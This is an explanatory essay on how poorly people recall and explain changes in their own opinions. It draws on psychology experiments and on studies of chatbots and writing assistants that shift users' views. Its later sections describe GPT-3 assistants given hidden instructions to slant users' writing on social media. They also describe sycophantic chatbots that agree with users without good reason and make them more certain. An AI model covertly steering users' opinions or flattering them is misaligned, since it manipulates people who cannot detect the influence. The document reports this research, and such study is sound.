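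Suppose a student rated her skills at 5 out of 10 both before and after the course. If she assumes the course raised her skills by 2 points, she will recall an earlier rating of 5 − 2 = 3. Her memory has moved away from her present rating, so a general pull of memory towards the present cannot be the whole explanation, and her beliefs about change must also matter.

A similar error may occur with political views. In Markus's survey, parents thought their own views had changed more than their children thought theirs had, although the two generations did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed. Lowenthal and Loewenstein connect this with the popular belief that people grow more conservative as they age. People who hold that belief will tend to remember their younger selves as more progressive than they were.

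Wolfe and Williams suggest that faulty memory may also explain some well-known findings on polarisation. In these experiments, people read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue, and many report afterwards that their original view has grown more extreme, but ratings taken before and after the reading tend not to show this. However, participants were asked directly whether their views had changed, so some may have remembered their earlier view correctly and used the question to express how strongly they felt.

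It is hard to predict which error a given person will make. Ross accepted that people apply their assumptions about change only under some conditions but did not explore which ones, according to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection*, a study of how Romanians remember their political and economic past.

### Defending an answer one never gave

People can remember their own opinions so poorly that they accept someone else's version of them. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) used a method called choice blindness, in which researchers secretly alter a person's answer and present it to her as her own.

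The analysis covered 140 people in the first experiment and 232 in the second, mostly young adults in Sweden. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political statements, such as a proposal that the state take over schools from local authorities. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of the four to the other side of the scale, turning support into opposition or the reverse. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what position it expressed, while the other half also had to explain their reasons. Anyone could change an answer by pressing a button.

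Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They accepted the rest, and those who had to explain their answers gave reasons for positions they had not taken. They had been more confident about the answers they corrected than the ones they accepted. Average confidence was 70 out of 100 for corrected answers and 56 for accepted ones in the first experiment, and 77 and 58 in the second. People who did better on a short test of analytical thinking caught more of the alterations. Self-reported political involvement made no detectable difference.

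Participants rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after a week, which could help show whether they had accepted the altered answers only to avoid disputing what was on the tablet. The software altered a random selection of answers, so the fairest test compares all altered answers, including those that people caught, with unaltered ones. On a 100-point scale, altered answers moved further towards the false version than unaltered ones did, by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 12.1 in the second. A week later, the differences were about 5 and 7 points.

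Most of this movement came from the answers that people had accepted. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side from the original rating, compared with 12% and 17% of unaltered answers. Part of this difference must be because people had held the accepted answers less confidently to begin with.

Strandberg and colleagues conclude that defending a false answer moves people's views further toward it. Among the altered answers that participants accepted, the shift was about 10 points larger when they had explained their reasons. However, participants asked to explain also corrected more alterations (53% compared with 44% in the first experiment), so those who still accepted them were a more select group, perhaps with weaker opinions. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift, which could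 be due to chance.

Participants' trust in the tablet was reasonable. A record of an answer given minutes earlier is normally better evidence than a vague memory, and most people have no reason to suspect that someone has changed it. A record of one's views is therefore reliable only if it is kept where others can't alter it.

### What might happen after a conversation with AI

The findings on AI conversations described so far come from belief ratings before and after the conversation, and from questions about change or influence. They don't include people's recollections of what they used to believe. The size of any memory error after talking with a chatbot therefore has to be inferred from experiments with essays, discussions and texts, and there are reasons to expect both smaller and larger errors than in those experiments.

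In most AI experiments, participants rate their view shortly before the conversation, and many can probably still remember the number ten minutes later. Wolfe and Williams waited weeks before asking their students to recall it. Outside experiments, nobody asks people to rate their view before they open a chatbot, so a user who wonders a month later whether it changed her mind may never have put her earlier view into words. The closest comparison is probably the discussion groups in Goethals and Reckman's experiment, where a single persuasive partner led students to misremember which side they had been on.

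Unlike ordinary drift in opinion, a conversation with an AI also gives people an obvious reason to think they might have changed. Many participants in the study by Hewitt and colleagues said a chatbot had changed their views, so people do not always assume stability in this setting. Someone who has read that AI is extremely persuasive may assume a large change and remember her earlier view as further from her present one than it was. People who think a machine could never influence them may assume no change, even if their ratings have moved 15 points.

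Researchers could test this by having people rate their opinions and say how persuasive they expect an AI to be, several weeks before they talk to one. They would then randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or an unrelated one and ask everyone to recall their earlier opinion rating. If Ross is right, people who expect AI to be persuasive should remember more change than people who do not, even when their ratings have moved by the same amount.

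## Why people misread the causes of their own opinions

Suppose the woman who moved from 40 to 55 on assisted dying finds a note of her first rating, realizes that her view changed, and tries to work out why. She would probably say that the safeguards persuaded her. She may be right, but people give explanations like this just as readily when they are wrong.

### Explanations that miss the cause

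Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. People know the results, such as liking a film, and often what they were thinking about at the time. But when asked for the cause, they work out a plausible one, much as they would if asked about a stranger.

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's demonstrations, 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked whether it had influenced them, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have looked along the row from left to right and put off choosing until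 the end, as shoppers often do.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word (in this case "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

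Some of these answers may have been correct. If 10% would have given the word anyway, about half of those who gave it didn't need the word pair, and a student whose mother used Tide could have been one of them. As a group, though, the students were mistaken. When the researchers asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports didn't match the real effects well. For some words nobody reported any influence, and for one, more than twice as many students reported being influenced as probably were.

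People also credit causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

### Common theories about causes

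Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain themselves using theories they share with the people around them, for example that worry keeps people awake or that shoppers like stockings for their knit. If so, outsiders who know only the outline of a situation should be able to explain a person's judgement about as well as the person can.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction with a fictional job application. They varied five facts about the applicant: whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a car accident, and was someone the participant expected to meet. Participants judged her on four qualities and then said how each fact had affected each judgement. People who had not seen the application guessed how facts like these would affect their own judgement. The table gives the correlations.

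| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' explanations compared with actual effects | Participants' explanations compared with outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants could say what had affected their judgement of her intelligence, but not what had affected their other three judgements. The outsiders were just as accurate about intelligence (0.98) and about as inaccurate about the rest. According to Nisbett and Wilson, both groups were applying the same theories about what affects such judgements, and these theories are accurate for intelligence because everybody knows that a good academic record is supposed to count. They conclude that a correct explanation is evidence of self-insight only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

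This standard is demanding. In the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, people said that facts and evidence had persuaded them, and the results supported their explanation. But someone who had only heard the dialogues described would probably have given the same explanation.

### How far the claim holds

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, which makes their claim hard to refute. If someone names the right cause, Nisbett and Wilson can say she guessed it, and if she describes the steps in her thinking, they can call those steps results of the process rather than the process itself. They responded similarly to a psychology professor who said he had solved a puzzle by picturing monkeys swinging from trees. They accepted that he had the image and that it may have helped, but denied that it was the process by which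 he solved the puzzle.

The comparison with outsiders partly answers this objection, because participants could have been more accurate than the outsiders but weren't. However, each correlation in the table rests on only five facts, too few for a value of 0.14 to rule out fairly good self-knowledge. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilled coffee made half the participants like the applicant more and the other half like her less, every participant could correctly report its effect on them, yet the averages would show no effect. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements.

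Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. Some people may have denied the influence of the stockings' position to avoid looking silly. The researchers also looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. And they questioned people afterward, so their results don't show whether someone interrupted in mid-thought would answer more accurately. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud while solving problems regard what they say as useful evidence.

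Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about the cause of an opinion when that cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible alternatives. Someone hit by a stranger in the street, for example, can correctly say why he dislikes the stranger. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers also have some idea which information they rely on, probably because their training taught them what to look for.

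On this narrower view, which the evidence supports better, people often infer the causes of their opinions and get them wrong when the real cause is one they wouldn't think of. A person persuaded by a chatbot's claim about safeguards may well identify that claim, because it is noticeable and plausible. She is less likely to mention the order of the chatbot's points or how fluently it wrote. Nisbett and Wilson also expect people to overlook the influence of things that did not happen. If the chatbot leaves out the best argument against assisted dying and she has never heard it, she can hardly name that omission as a reason for her 55, though it may have contributed.

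### Looking outward to find out what one believes

There is also a philosophical reason why introspection might reveal so little about the causes of beliefs, even if it reveals the beliefs themselves very well. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people don't normally find out what they believe by looking inside themselves. In a passage that Gertler (2011) quotes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, someone asks Evans whether he thinks there will be a third world war. To answer, he has to consider the same things, such as armies and alliances, that he would consider if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this transparency, because a person looks through the question about their mind to a question about the world.

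It is puzzling that people can find out whether they believe there will be a war by considering whether there will be one. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) points out that political turmoil in Eastern Europe is evidence about war but doesn't seem to be evidence about anybody's beliefs. According to *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Evans did not explicitly say how one gets from "there will be a war" to "I believe there will be a war". One proposal is that the inference is safe because anyone who sincerely concludes that there will be a war thereby believes it.

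Richard Moran offers another answer in his book *Authority and Estrangement*. According to the summary in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), he holds that people can know their own attitudes without evidence about themselves, and can declare them with an authority that no outside observer has. On this view, a woman who considers whether assisted dying should be legal is making up her mind, and she knows her answer because it is her own decision about what to think.

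People don't always work out what they believe about a subject by thinking about the subject itself. In an example of Gertler's, someone knows that she believes a war is coming because she remembers telling a friend so that morning. It is also unclear whether Evans meant his account to cover anything besides beliefs. His account fits an opinion on legalising assisted dying, which a person can settle by thinking about the practice, better than it fits a vague dislike of a politician.

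Where the account does apply, it helps explain why people struggle to trace the causes of their opinions. To find out what she thinks now, the woman with the 55 considers the suffering of dying patients, the pressure that relatives might put on them and the safeguards against it, and concludes that she is mildly in favour. She would have reached the same conclusion from the same considerations if she had known about the safeguards for ten years. She can therefore learn from her answer what she believes today, but not when or how she came to believe it.

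Someone who is rightly sure of what she thinks could easily feel just as sure of why she thinks it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, perhaps the most widely accepted view among philosophers is that self-knowledge is more secure than what people learn through their senses, though not completely certain. Even if that is true of knowing what one believes now, it doesn't extend to knowing how one came to believe it.

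### Remembering the moment of conviction

People do sometimes remember being convinced. The woman might recall reading the chatbot's third reply and thinking, "I didn't know that. Perhaps I've been wrong." This fits Evans's account, because she knows about that moment from memory, not from thinking about assisted dying. If she later forgot the moment, she could still work out that she was mildly in favour, but not that the chatbot had influenced her.

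Her memory is good evidence that the chatbot's reply played some part, but weaker evidence that it was the whole cause. A relative's illness the month before might have made her receptive to an argument she would otherwise have dismissed, and she may not remember thinking about the relative.

People can also credit a memorable event with an effect that something else caused, as an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier (1931) suggests. Nisbett and Wilson describe how Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both at once. When people got stuck, he set one cord swinging, as if by accident. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum until they could catch it. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Before giving the hint,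 Maier had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. Everyone who saw it said that it had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

### Why persuasion by argument feels like learning

People often change their minds without a moment of conviction that they could later remember. After the group discussions in which Goethals and Reckman changed students' views on busing, no student said that the discussion had changed their position. Most said that it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought. They noticed no change partly because they misremembered their old opinions, but the discussion probably had broadened their awareness, since they had just heard arguments that were new to them.

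An argument directs attention to its subject. While the woman reads about safeguards, she thinks about doctors and waiting periods, not about the chatbot's aims or her own rating. If she accepts what she reads, it becomes part of what she knows about assisted dying, and she uses it like anything else she knows. Flattery or nagging might have made her feel that someone was trying to change her mind. When she looks back for that kind of influence, she finds only facts about the subject, so she says she learned something.

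She may be right. If the safeguards exist, the chatbot both taught her something and influenced her. But she would have had the same experience if the chatbot had invented the safeguards. The feeling of having learned something shows that a person has accepted a claim, whether or not the claim is true. That may be why people in the experiments by Costello and colleagues credited the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories with more new information than the one that debunked them.

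Naive realism is psychologists' term for the conviction that one sees the world objectively. A naive realist expects reasonable people to share her opinions and expects the facts to persuade those who don't, as Nautilus' *Are You a Naive Realist* explains. She regards anyone who still disagrees as unreasonable or biased. The same conviction could shape how she understands her own changes of mind. If her new opinion simply seems to fit the facts, she has little reason to look for another cause.

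### The bias blind spot

People who see their own opinions this way should notice bias mainly in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

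Because Stanford students might really be less biased than most Americans, the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. On average, they rated their own bias at 5.05 and the average classmate's at 5.85. These ratings can't all be right, because the members of a class can't on average be less biased than its average member. But the difference was clear for only four of the eight biases, so part of the first result may have come from the comparison with Americans in general. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco's airport also found that people considered themselves less biased than those around them, and later experiments have replicated the basic result.

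The second group of students rated themselves as slightly more prone than their classmates to procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, although chance could explain the difference. People tend to notice these failings in themselves, either at the time or once a deadline has passed. Pronin and colleagues argue that the blind spot mostly concerns biases that people cannot notice in themselves. They couldn't fully separate this explanation from vanity, because the biases that are hardest to notice also tend to be more embarrassing.

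In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read about how a bias toward doing so could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot partly to naive realism and partly to the weight people give to introspection. People look inward for signs of bias but find none, because bias mostly operates outside awareness. This would also explain why people's accounts of themselves can differ from their accounts of others when the question is about bias, even though Nisbett and Wilson found that self-accounts closely resembled outsiders' guesses. A person knows that propaganda sways people in general, but when she looks for its influence on herself, she finds only reasons for her opinion and concludes that she is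 an exception.

### The third-person effect

Much the same happens when people judge the media's influence. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, Davison (1983) proposed that people generally expect a persuasive message to affect others more than themselves. One of his examples, which Monck recounts in *The Third Person Effect*, comes from American opinion polls in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude towards Jews in the United States. In one of the polls, over half expected it to change other people's attitudes, for better or worse.

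*Understanding the third-person perception* (Sun, Pan and Shen, 2008) combined 106 studies and found that people's tendency to think messages influence others more than themselves held across different research procedures. Its size depended on the message and the people compared, including whether being influenced by the message seemed desirable and how vulnerable the others appeared.

Most of these studies recorded only how much people thought they and others were influenced. A difference between the two estimates can't show which one is wrong, and Davison wondered whether people exaggerate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves*, tested this in New Zealand by comparing both estimates with the actual change. Participants read a text, then rated their current attitudes and the attitudes they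 had held before reading it. They did the same for other people in the group they were recruited from.

In the first study, 65 students rated their attitudes to gun control a week before reading a text against it. In the second and third studies, with 87 and 92 participants, the researchers estimated actual change by comparing people who read a text on fossil fuels with a control group who did not. The table shows the average movement towards the text's position on a seven-point scale.

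| | Text for gun ownership | Text for fossil fuels | Text against fossil fuels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change that took place | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Felt change | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Change they attributed to others | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

In all three studies, people underestimated how much their own views had changed, but their estimates for others were close to accurate. They made the same error with the text against fossil fuels, even though most participants probably thought it respectable to agree with it. The studies were too small to prove that the estimates of others' change were accurate, and participants did misjudge where others stood, for example by overestimating their classmates' support for guns. Still, their estimates of their own change would have been more accurate if they had assumed that the text had influenced them as much as they thought it had influenced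 everyone else.

People also tend to think that advice from AI influences others more than themselves. In Krügel and colleagues' study of moral advice from ChatGPT, 80% of participants thought they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought others would have.

Someone who believes that others are easier to influence may still be right. People who already agree with a message have less room to move towards it, and some people are better at spotting falsehoods. Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, compared people's beliefs about their susceptibility to false news with their actual susceptibility in surveys of 10,004 Americans. Of those who thought others more susceptible than themselves, 62–68% were less susceptible than average, whereas about half would have been if their belief were unrelated to the truth.

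A person can be harder to persuade than most people and still have been persuaded. Suppose a chatbot shifts people's views by 12 points on average and shifts one man's by 8. He is right to think he is less easily swayed than average, but he would be wrong to conclude that his view barely changed.

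## How well people judge the influence of AI on their views

In a study by Krügel and colleagues, about 80% of the people who read moral advice written by ChatGPT thought they would have made the same judgement without it. Many of them may have been right, because advice often matches what a person would have chosen anyway. Comparing people who read opposite advice gives stronger evidence that participants misjudged its influence.

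### Advice on the trolley problem

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. A week later, they used three answers of each kind in an experiment, which they reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023).

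Each participant considered one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Before giving their own judgement, participants read a screenshot of one of the six answers, chosen at random. Some were told it came from ChatGPT, and the rest that it came from a moral advisor.

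People's judgements followed the advice in both versions, and in the bridge version the advice even reversed the majority's judgement. The researchers then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgement without the advice. Since there were only two possible judgements, each answer also shows which one the participant thought they would have made without it.

Suppose that 50 out of every 100 people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, 60 approve after reading advice in favour, and 40 approve after reading advice against. The advice may then have changed the minds of only 10 people in each group, and the other 90 can truthfully say that they would have judged the same without it. If 80% say this, that is not a sign of poor self-knowledge, and if anything, too many people are reporting an influence.

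The imagined judgements are a better test. Because the researchers assigned the advice at random, the two groups would have judged about the same without it. If people could subtract the advice's influence, about 50% of each group would imagine approving without it. If the figures are still 60% and 40%, some people have mistaken the advice for their own opinion, though nobody can tell which ones.

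The judgements people imagined making without the advice still differed according to the advice they had received, in both versions of the problem and whichever source they believed it came from. The difference shrank detectably only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge version. It did not shrink at all for ChatGPT's advice, so among the people who said they would have judged differently without that advice, about as many must have believed it had pushed them away from its recommendation as towards it. As a group, people who reported an influence were no better at identifying it than those who denied one.

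### Exclusions and transcripts

This result has a serious weakness. At the end of the experiment, the researchers asked participants who had advised them and what the advice had been. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 people recruited (41%) who answered both questions correctly. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, so they did not choose it to improve the result. But removing people on the basis of something they did after reading the advice can undo the benefits of random assignment.

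Excluding participants who misremember the advice could produce the pattern that Krügel and colleagues interpret as unnoticed influence, even if the advice influenced nobody. Suppose 50 out of 100 people in each group approve of the sacrifice. People may remember advice more accurately when they agree with it, so suppose 60% of those who agree with the advice recall it correctly, and 40% of those who disagree. After the exclusions, the group that read advice in favour has 30 approvers and 20 disapprovers, or 60% approval. The other group has 20 approvers and 30 disapprovers, or 40% approval, so the advice seems to have had a 20-point effect. When the researchers ask participants how they would have judged without the advice, everybody truthfully gives the same judgement as before, and the 20-point gap remains.

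Only a strong tendency of this kind could reverse a majority, so the advice probably did influence people. But the exclusions may have exaggerated both the effect and people's failure to notice it. About 96 participants remained for each combination of dilemma, advice and source, which is too few to rule out that people made some allowance for ChatGPT's influence.

Because participants saw a screenshot instead of having a live chat, everyone in a group read the same words, and the researchers knew exactly what the advice was. But participants couldn't object, ask for the other side or hear an answer to their own argument. A real conversation might persuade them more, and it might also give them more to remember, such as the moment when they gave in. The whole task took about five minutes, and some participants may never have thought about runaway trolleys before. Those participants would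 have had no earlier opinion to remember, so they would have had to guess what they would have said without the advice.

### Later studies of moral advice

In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) repeated the experiment in Japan and added a comparison with people who received no advice. In the first study, 111 people judged both versions of the trolley problem, among other tasks. Without advice, 50.5% approved of hitting the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. In the second study, a few weeks later, 1,814 other people received advice written by GPT-4, which Ikeda attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert.

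The advice affected judgements about the switch but had no detectable effect on judgements about the bridge. Ikeda suggests that arguments may have little effect on a judgement that rests on strong negative feelings. Most people may also have already had a firm view about pushing a stranger off a bridge. Either way, the reversal that Krügel and colleagues found on the bridge may not be typical. The switch result gives their findings more support, and selective exclusions cannot explain it because Ikeda analysed everyone who took part.

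Ikeda also asked people what they would have chosen without the advice, but counted them as influenced if this imagined choice differed from their actual one. On this measure, people who worried more about making wrong decisions were more open to influence. Each extra point on a seven-point worry scale raised the odds of a reported change by about 35% for AI advice and 27% for expert advice. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. But if people are poor at imagining what they would have chosen, these results may show who is willing to report an influence rather than who was influenced.

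In a further experiment with 1,269 people, published in 2026, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl varied whether the advice came with an ethical justification. People did not accept advice more readily when it was justified, whether they believed it came from a chatbot or a human moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice may simply offer an easy way out of a dilemma.

This makes it harder to tell what caused a moral judgement. Someone who reads that one death is better than five, and then approves of sacrificing one person, will naturally cite that argument as her reason. If a recommendation without an argument would have had the same effect, her explanation is wrong, even though she remembers the argument correctly and finds it convincing. The finding may not extend beyond such dilemmas. In the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, telling the AI to avoid facts and reasoning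 removed most of its effect.

### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can also influence people who haven't asked for advice. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, like predictive text in an email program. Hidden instructions made the assistant, which ran on GPT-3, argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

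People could ignore the suggestions, and about a quarter accepted none. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. Even so, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Both assistants shifted opinion by about 0.2 standard deviations.

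Judges read a sample of the assistants' complete sentences and found that 86% supported the intended side. Participants rarely objected to this imbalance. The table shows their answers, grouped by whether the assistant shared their view.

| | Assistant shared their view | Assistant opposed their view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denied that the suggestions were balanced and reasonable | 10% | 30% |
| Agreed that the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument | 34% | about 20% |

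People noticed the slant more often when it went against their views but were less likely to report any influence, perhaps because they had accepted fewer suggestions. The way the researchers sorted people may also have contributed. To avoid committing participants to an opinion, they waited until the end to ask what each had thought before the task. Someone who had been persuaded by the assistant, but misremembered having agreed with it all along, would appear in the first column.

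Good evidence suggests that people did misremember their earlier opinions in this way. Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, earlier opinions should have been about the same in every group, but the recalled opinions differed between groups by 14% of a standard deviation. The remembered opinion moved about two thirds as far as the present one if that figure compares each assisted group with the control group, or about a third as far if it compares the two assisted groups with each other. Either way, the assistant influenced how people remembered their earlier opinions, as the essays and discussions did in the other experiments.

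Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others later addressed the missing record of participants' earlier opinions in "Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues" (*Science Advances*, 2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the first of their two experiments had 1,485 people write about standardised tests in education. The second, with 1,097 people, covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and recorded participants' opinions weeks before they wrote.

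In the first experiment, people who used the biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than the control group, on a five-point scale. In the second, the ratings of people who used the assistant moved towards its side from those they had given beforehand, while the control group's did not. The roughly 30% of people in the first experiment who accepted no suggestions also shifted, so rereading one's own essay would not always reveal the influence. This shift is more convincing because people who reject every suggestion are probably more inclined than most to disagree with the assistant.

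Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three quarters of the participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and that most denied the assistant had influenced them. Warning people about the bias did not help. But the denials alone don't show how many people were mistaken. For example, if a quarter of the participants had moved by two points and the rest hadn't moved, the average shift would be half a point, and the three quarters who hadn't moved could correctly deny any influence.

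The experiments suggest why this influence might be hard to trace. In the first experiment, one group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions changed less than those of people who saw the suggestions while writing, so new information can't be the whole explanation. Dolan quotes Williams-Ceci on other possibilities, such as that people infer their attitude from what they have just written, or that writing makes one side's points easier to recall. People who can't identify an argument that persuaded them might therefore wrongly conclude that they weren't influenced.

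### What people do notice

Some self-reports match the effects of AI rather well. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports that, in its first experiment, the versions of the chatbot that people said they learned more from also tended to change attitudes more, with a correlation of 0.87. In the second experiment, the correlation was 0.85 across eight persuasion strategies. These close matches suggest that people have at least some idea of how a conversation affected them.

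A correlation between averages does not show that individuals know how far they have changed. Suppose one chatbot gives many facts and another gives few. Users of the first rate their learning at 70 out of 100 on average and change their attitude by 8 points. Users of the second rate it at 40 and change by 2 points. The chatbot with the higher average rating also produces the larger average change. Yet among users of the first chatbot, those who rated their learning at 80 may have changed no more than those who rated it at 60. In that case, we could use a person's rating to infer which chatbot she probably used, but not whether she changed more or less than its other users.

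The question was also about learning new information, and people can answer it by thinking about the conversation rather than about themselves. A reader of the transcripts could probably tell which chatbot gave more facts. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, participants would have to do better than such a reader to show self-insight.

Participants also reported how strongly they had experienced the process each strategy was supposed to trigger, such as emotion when the AI was trying to stir emotions. They tended to report the intended process more strongly than the others, so people could recognise, at least on average, what kind of appeal the AI had used. This can help them trace what changed their views, although the appeal they notice is not always the one that works.

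Self-reported learning was much less informative about what people did. Its correlation with the effect on petition signing was −0.15 in the first experiment and −0.16 in the second. A modest relationship could still exist, because with only eight strategies, a correlation of −0.16 is compatible with true values from about −0.8 to 0.6, and all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (16 to 24 percentage points). But there is no sign that people's sense of having learned something predicts whether a chatbot will affect their behaviour.

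One reason may be that attitudes moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. A supporter who signs after talking with a chatbot may be right that her opinion hasn't changed, but she will miss the influence on her behaviour if she looks only for a change of opinion.

Asking people directly whether their views changed gives mixed evidence of how well they judge this. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, 44% of people said the chatbot had changed their views on American political issues, and the same share said so for AI policy. But individual ratings had moved further on AI policy, by an average of 1.30 points out of 10 compared with 0.94. If people had noticed how much their views changed, more of them might have reported a change on AI policy. However, many people probably had no settled opinions about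 AI policy, and their ratings may have varied more for that reason alone.

Ratings of persuasiveness may be an even poorer guide to actual belief change. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) had 1,000 people spend a few minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with a version of GPT-5 that took a set position. People rated the chatbot as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion. People who already agree with a chatbot have little room to move toward its position, so when they call it persuasive, they may often mean that they think it was right.

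### When the AI changes its position

A conversation can bring a person's and a chatbot's positions closer together without changing the person's opinion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. One group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. Two other groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which began on the opposing side. In one of these groups, the model also had personal information about the participant.

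Participants rated their agreement before and after each debate on a nine-point scale, which the researchers converted to five points. After each debate, the researchers had the AI give its own rating based on the conversation. Participants also rated how similar their position and the AI's had been at the beginning and at the end, on a scale from 1 to 9. Because the two scales have different lengths, the table also shows how much the gap closed as a share of each scale's range (4 points for the first and 8 for the second).

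| | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra change in participants' opinions, compared with the reading group | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Change in the AI's position | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| Measured closing of the gap (five-point scale) | 1.77 | 1.91 |
| Measured closing as a share of the range | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Perceived closing of the gap (nine-point scale) | 2.32 | 2.92 |
| Perceived closing as a share of the range | 0.29 | 0.36 |

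Neither increase in how much participants changed their own views was statistically distinguishable from zero. In 44 of the 84 standard debates, the gap between the person's position and the AI's narrowed mainly because the AI moved, and in 22 mainly because the person did. People underestimated how far the gap had closed, but because it closed mostly through the AI's concessions, this does not show that their own opinions changed without their noticing.

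The underestimate is itself uncertain because it assumes that a given share of a scale from "very different" to "very similar" means the same as that share of a scale of agreement, and people may not use the two scales in the same way. The published group sizes also add up to 249, although the article gives the number analysed as 259. The AI may have persuaded some people even though opinion change differed little between the groups. The reading group had also seen an opposing argument, and its ratings changed by 0.75 points on average, counting changes in either direction.

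The AI's concessions could still influence people in a different way. Someone who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes until it agrees with her may conclude that her arguments were good. If it would have agreed with almost anyone, its agreement is poor evidence that she is right.

### Growing more certain with an agreeable chatbot

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users without good reason. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that researchers have measured it in several ways, including how often a model accepts false claims, takes the user's side in a personal conflict or supports the user's political views.

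Suppose a man rates his support for legal assisted dying at 70, discusses it with a chatbot that agrees with everything he says, and then rates it at 85. His measured change is 15 points, the same as that of the woman who went from 40 to 55. If a friend asks whether the chatbot changed his mind, he will say no, and in the ordinary sense he is right, because he is only surer of the opinion he already had. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that responses in a highly confident tone tended to change how strongly people held their beliefs but were less likely to make them switch sides, so such changes may be common.

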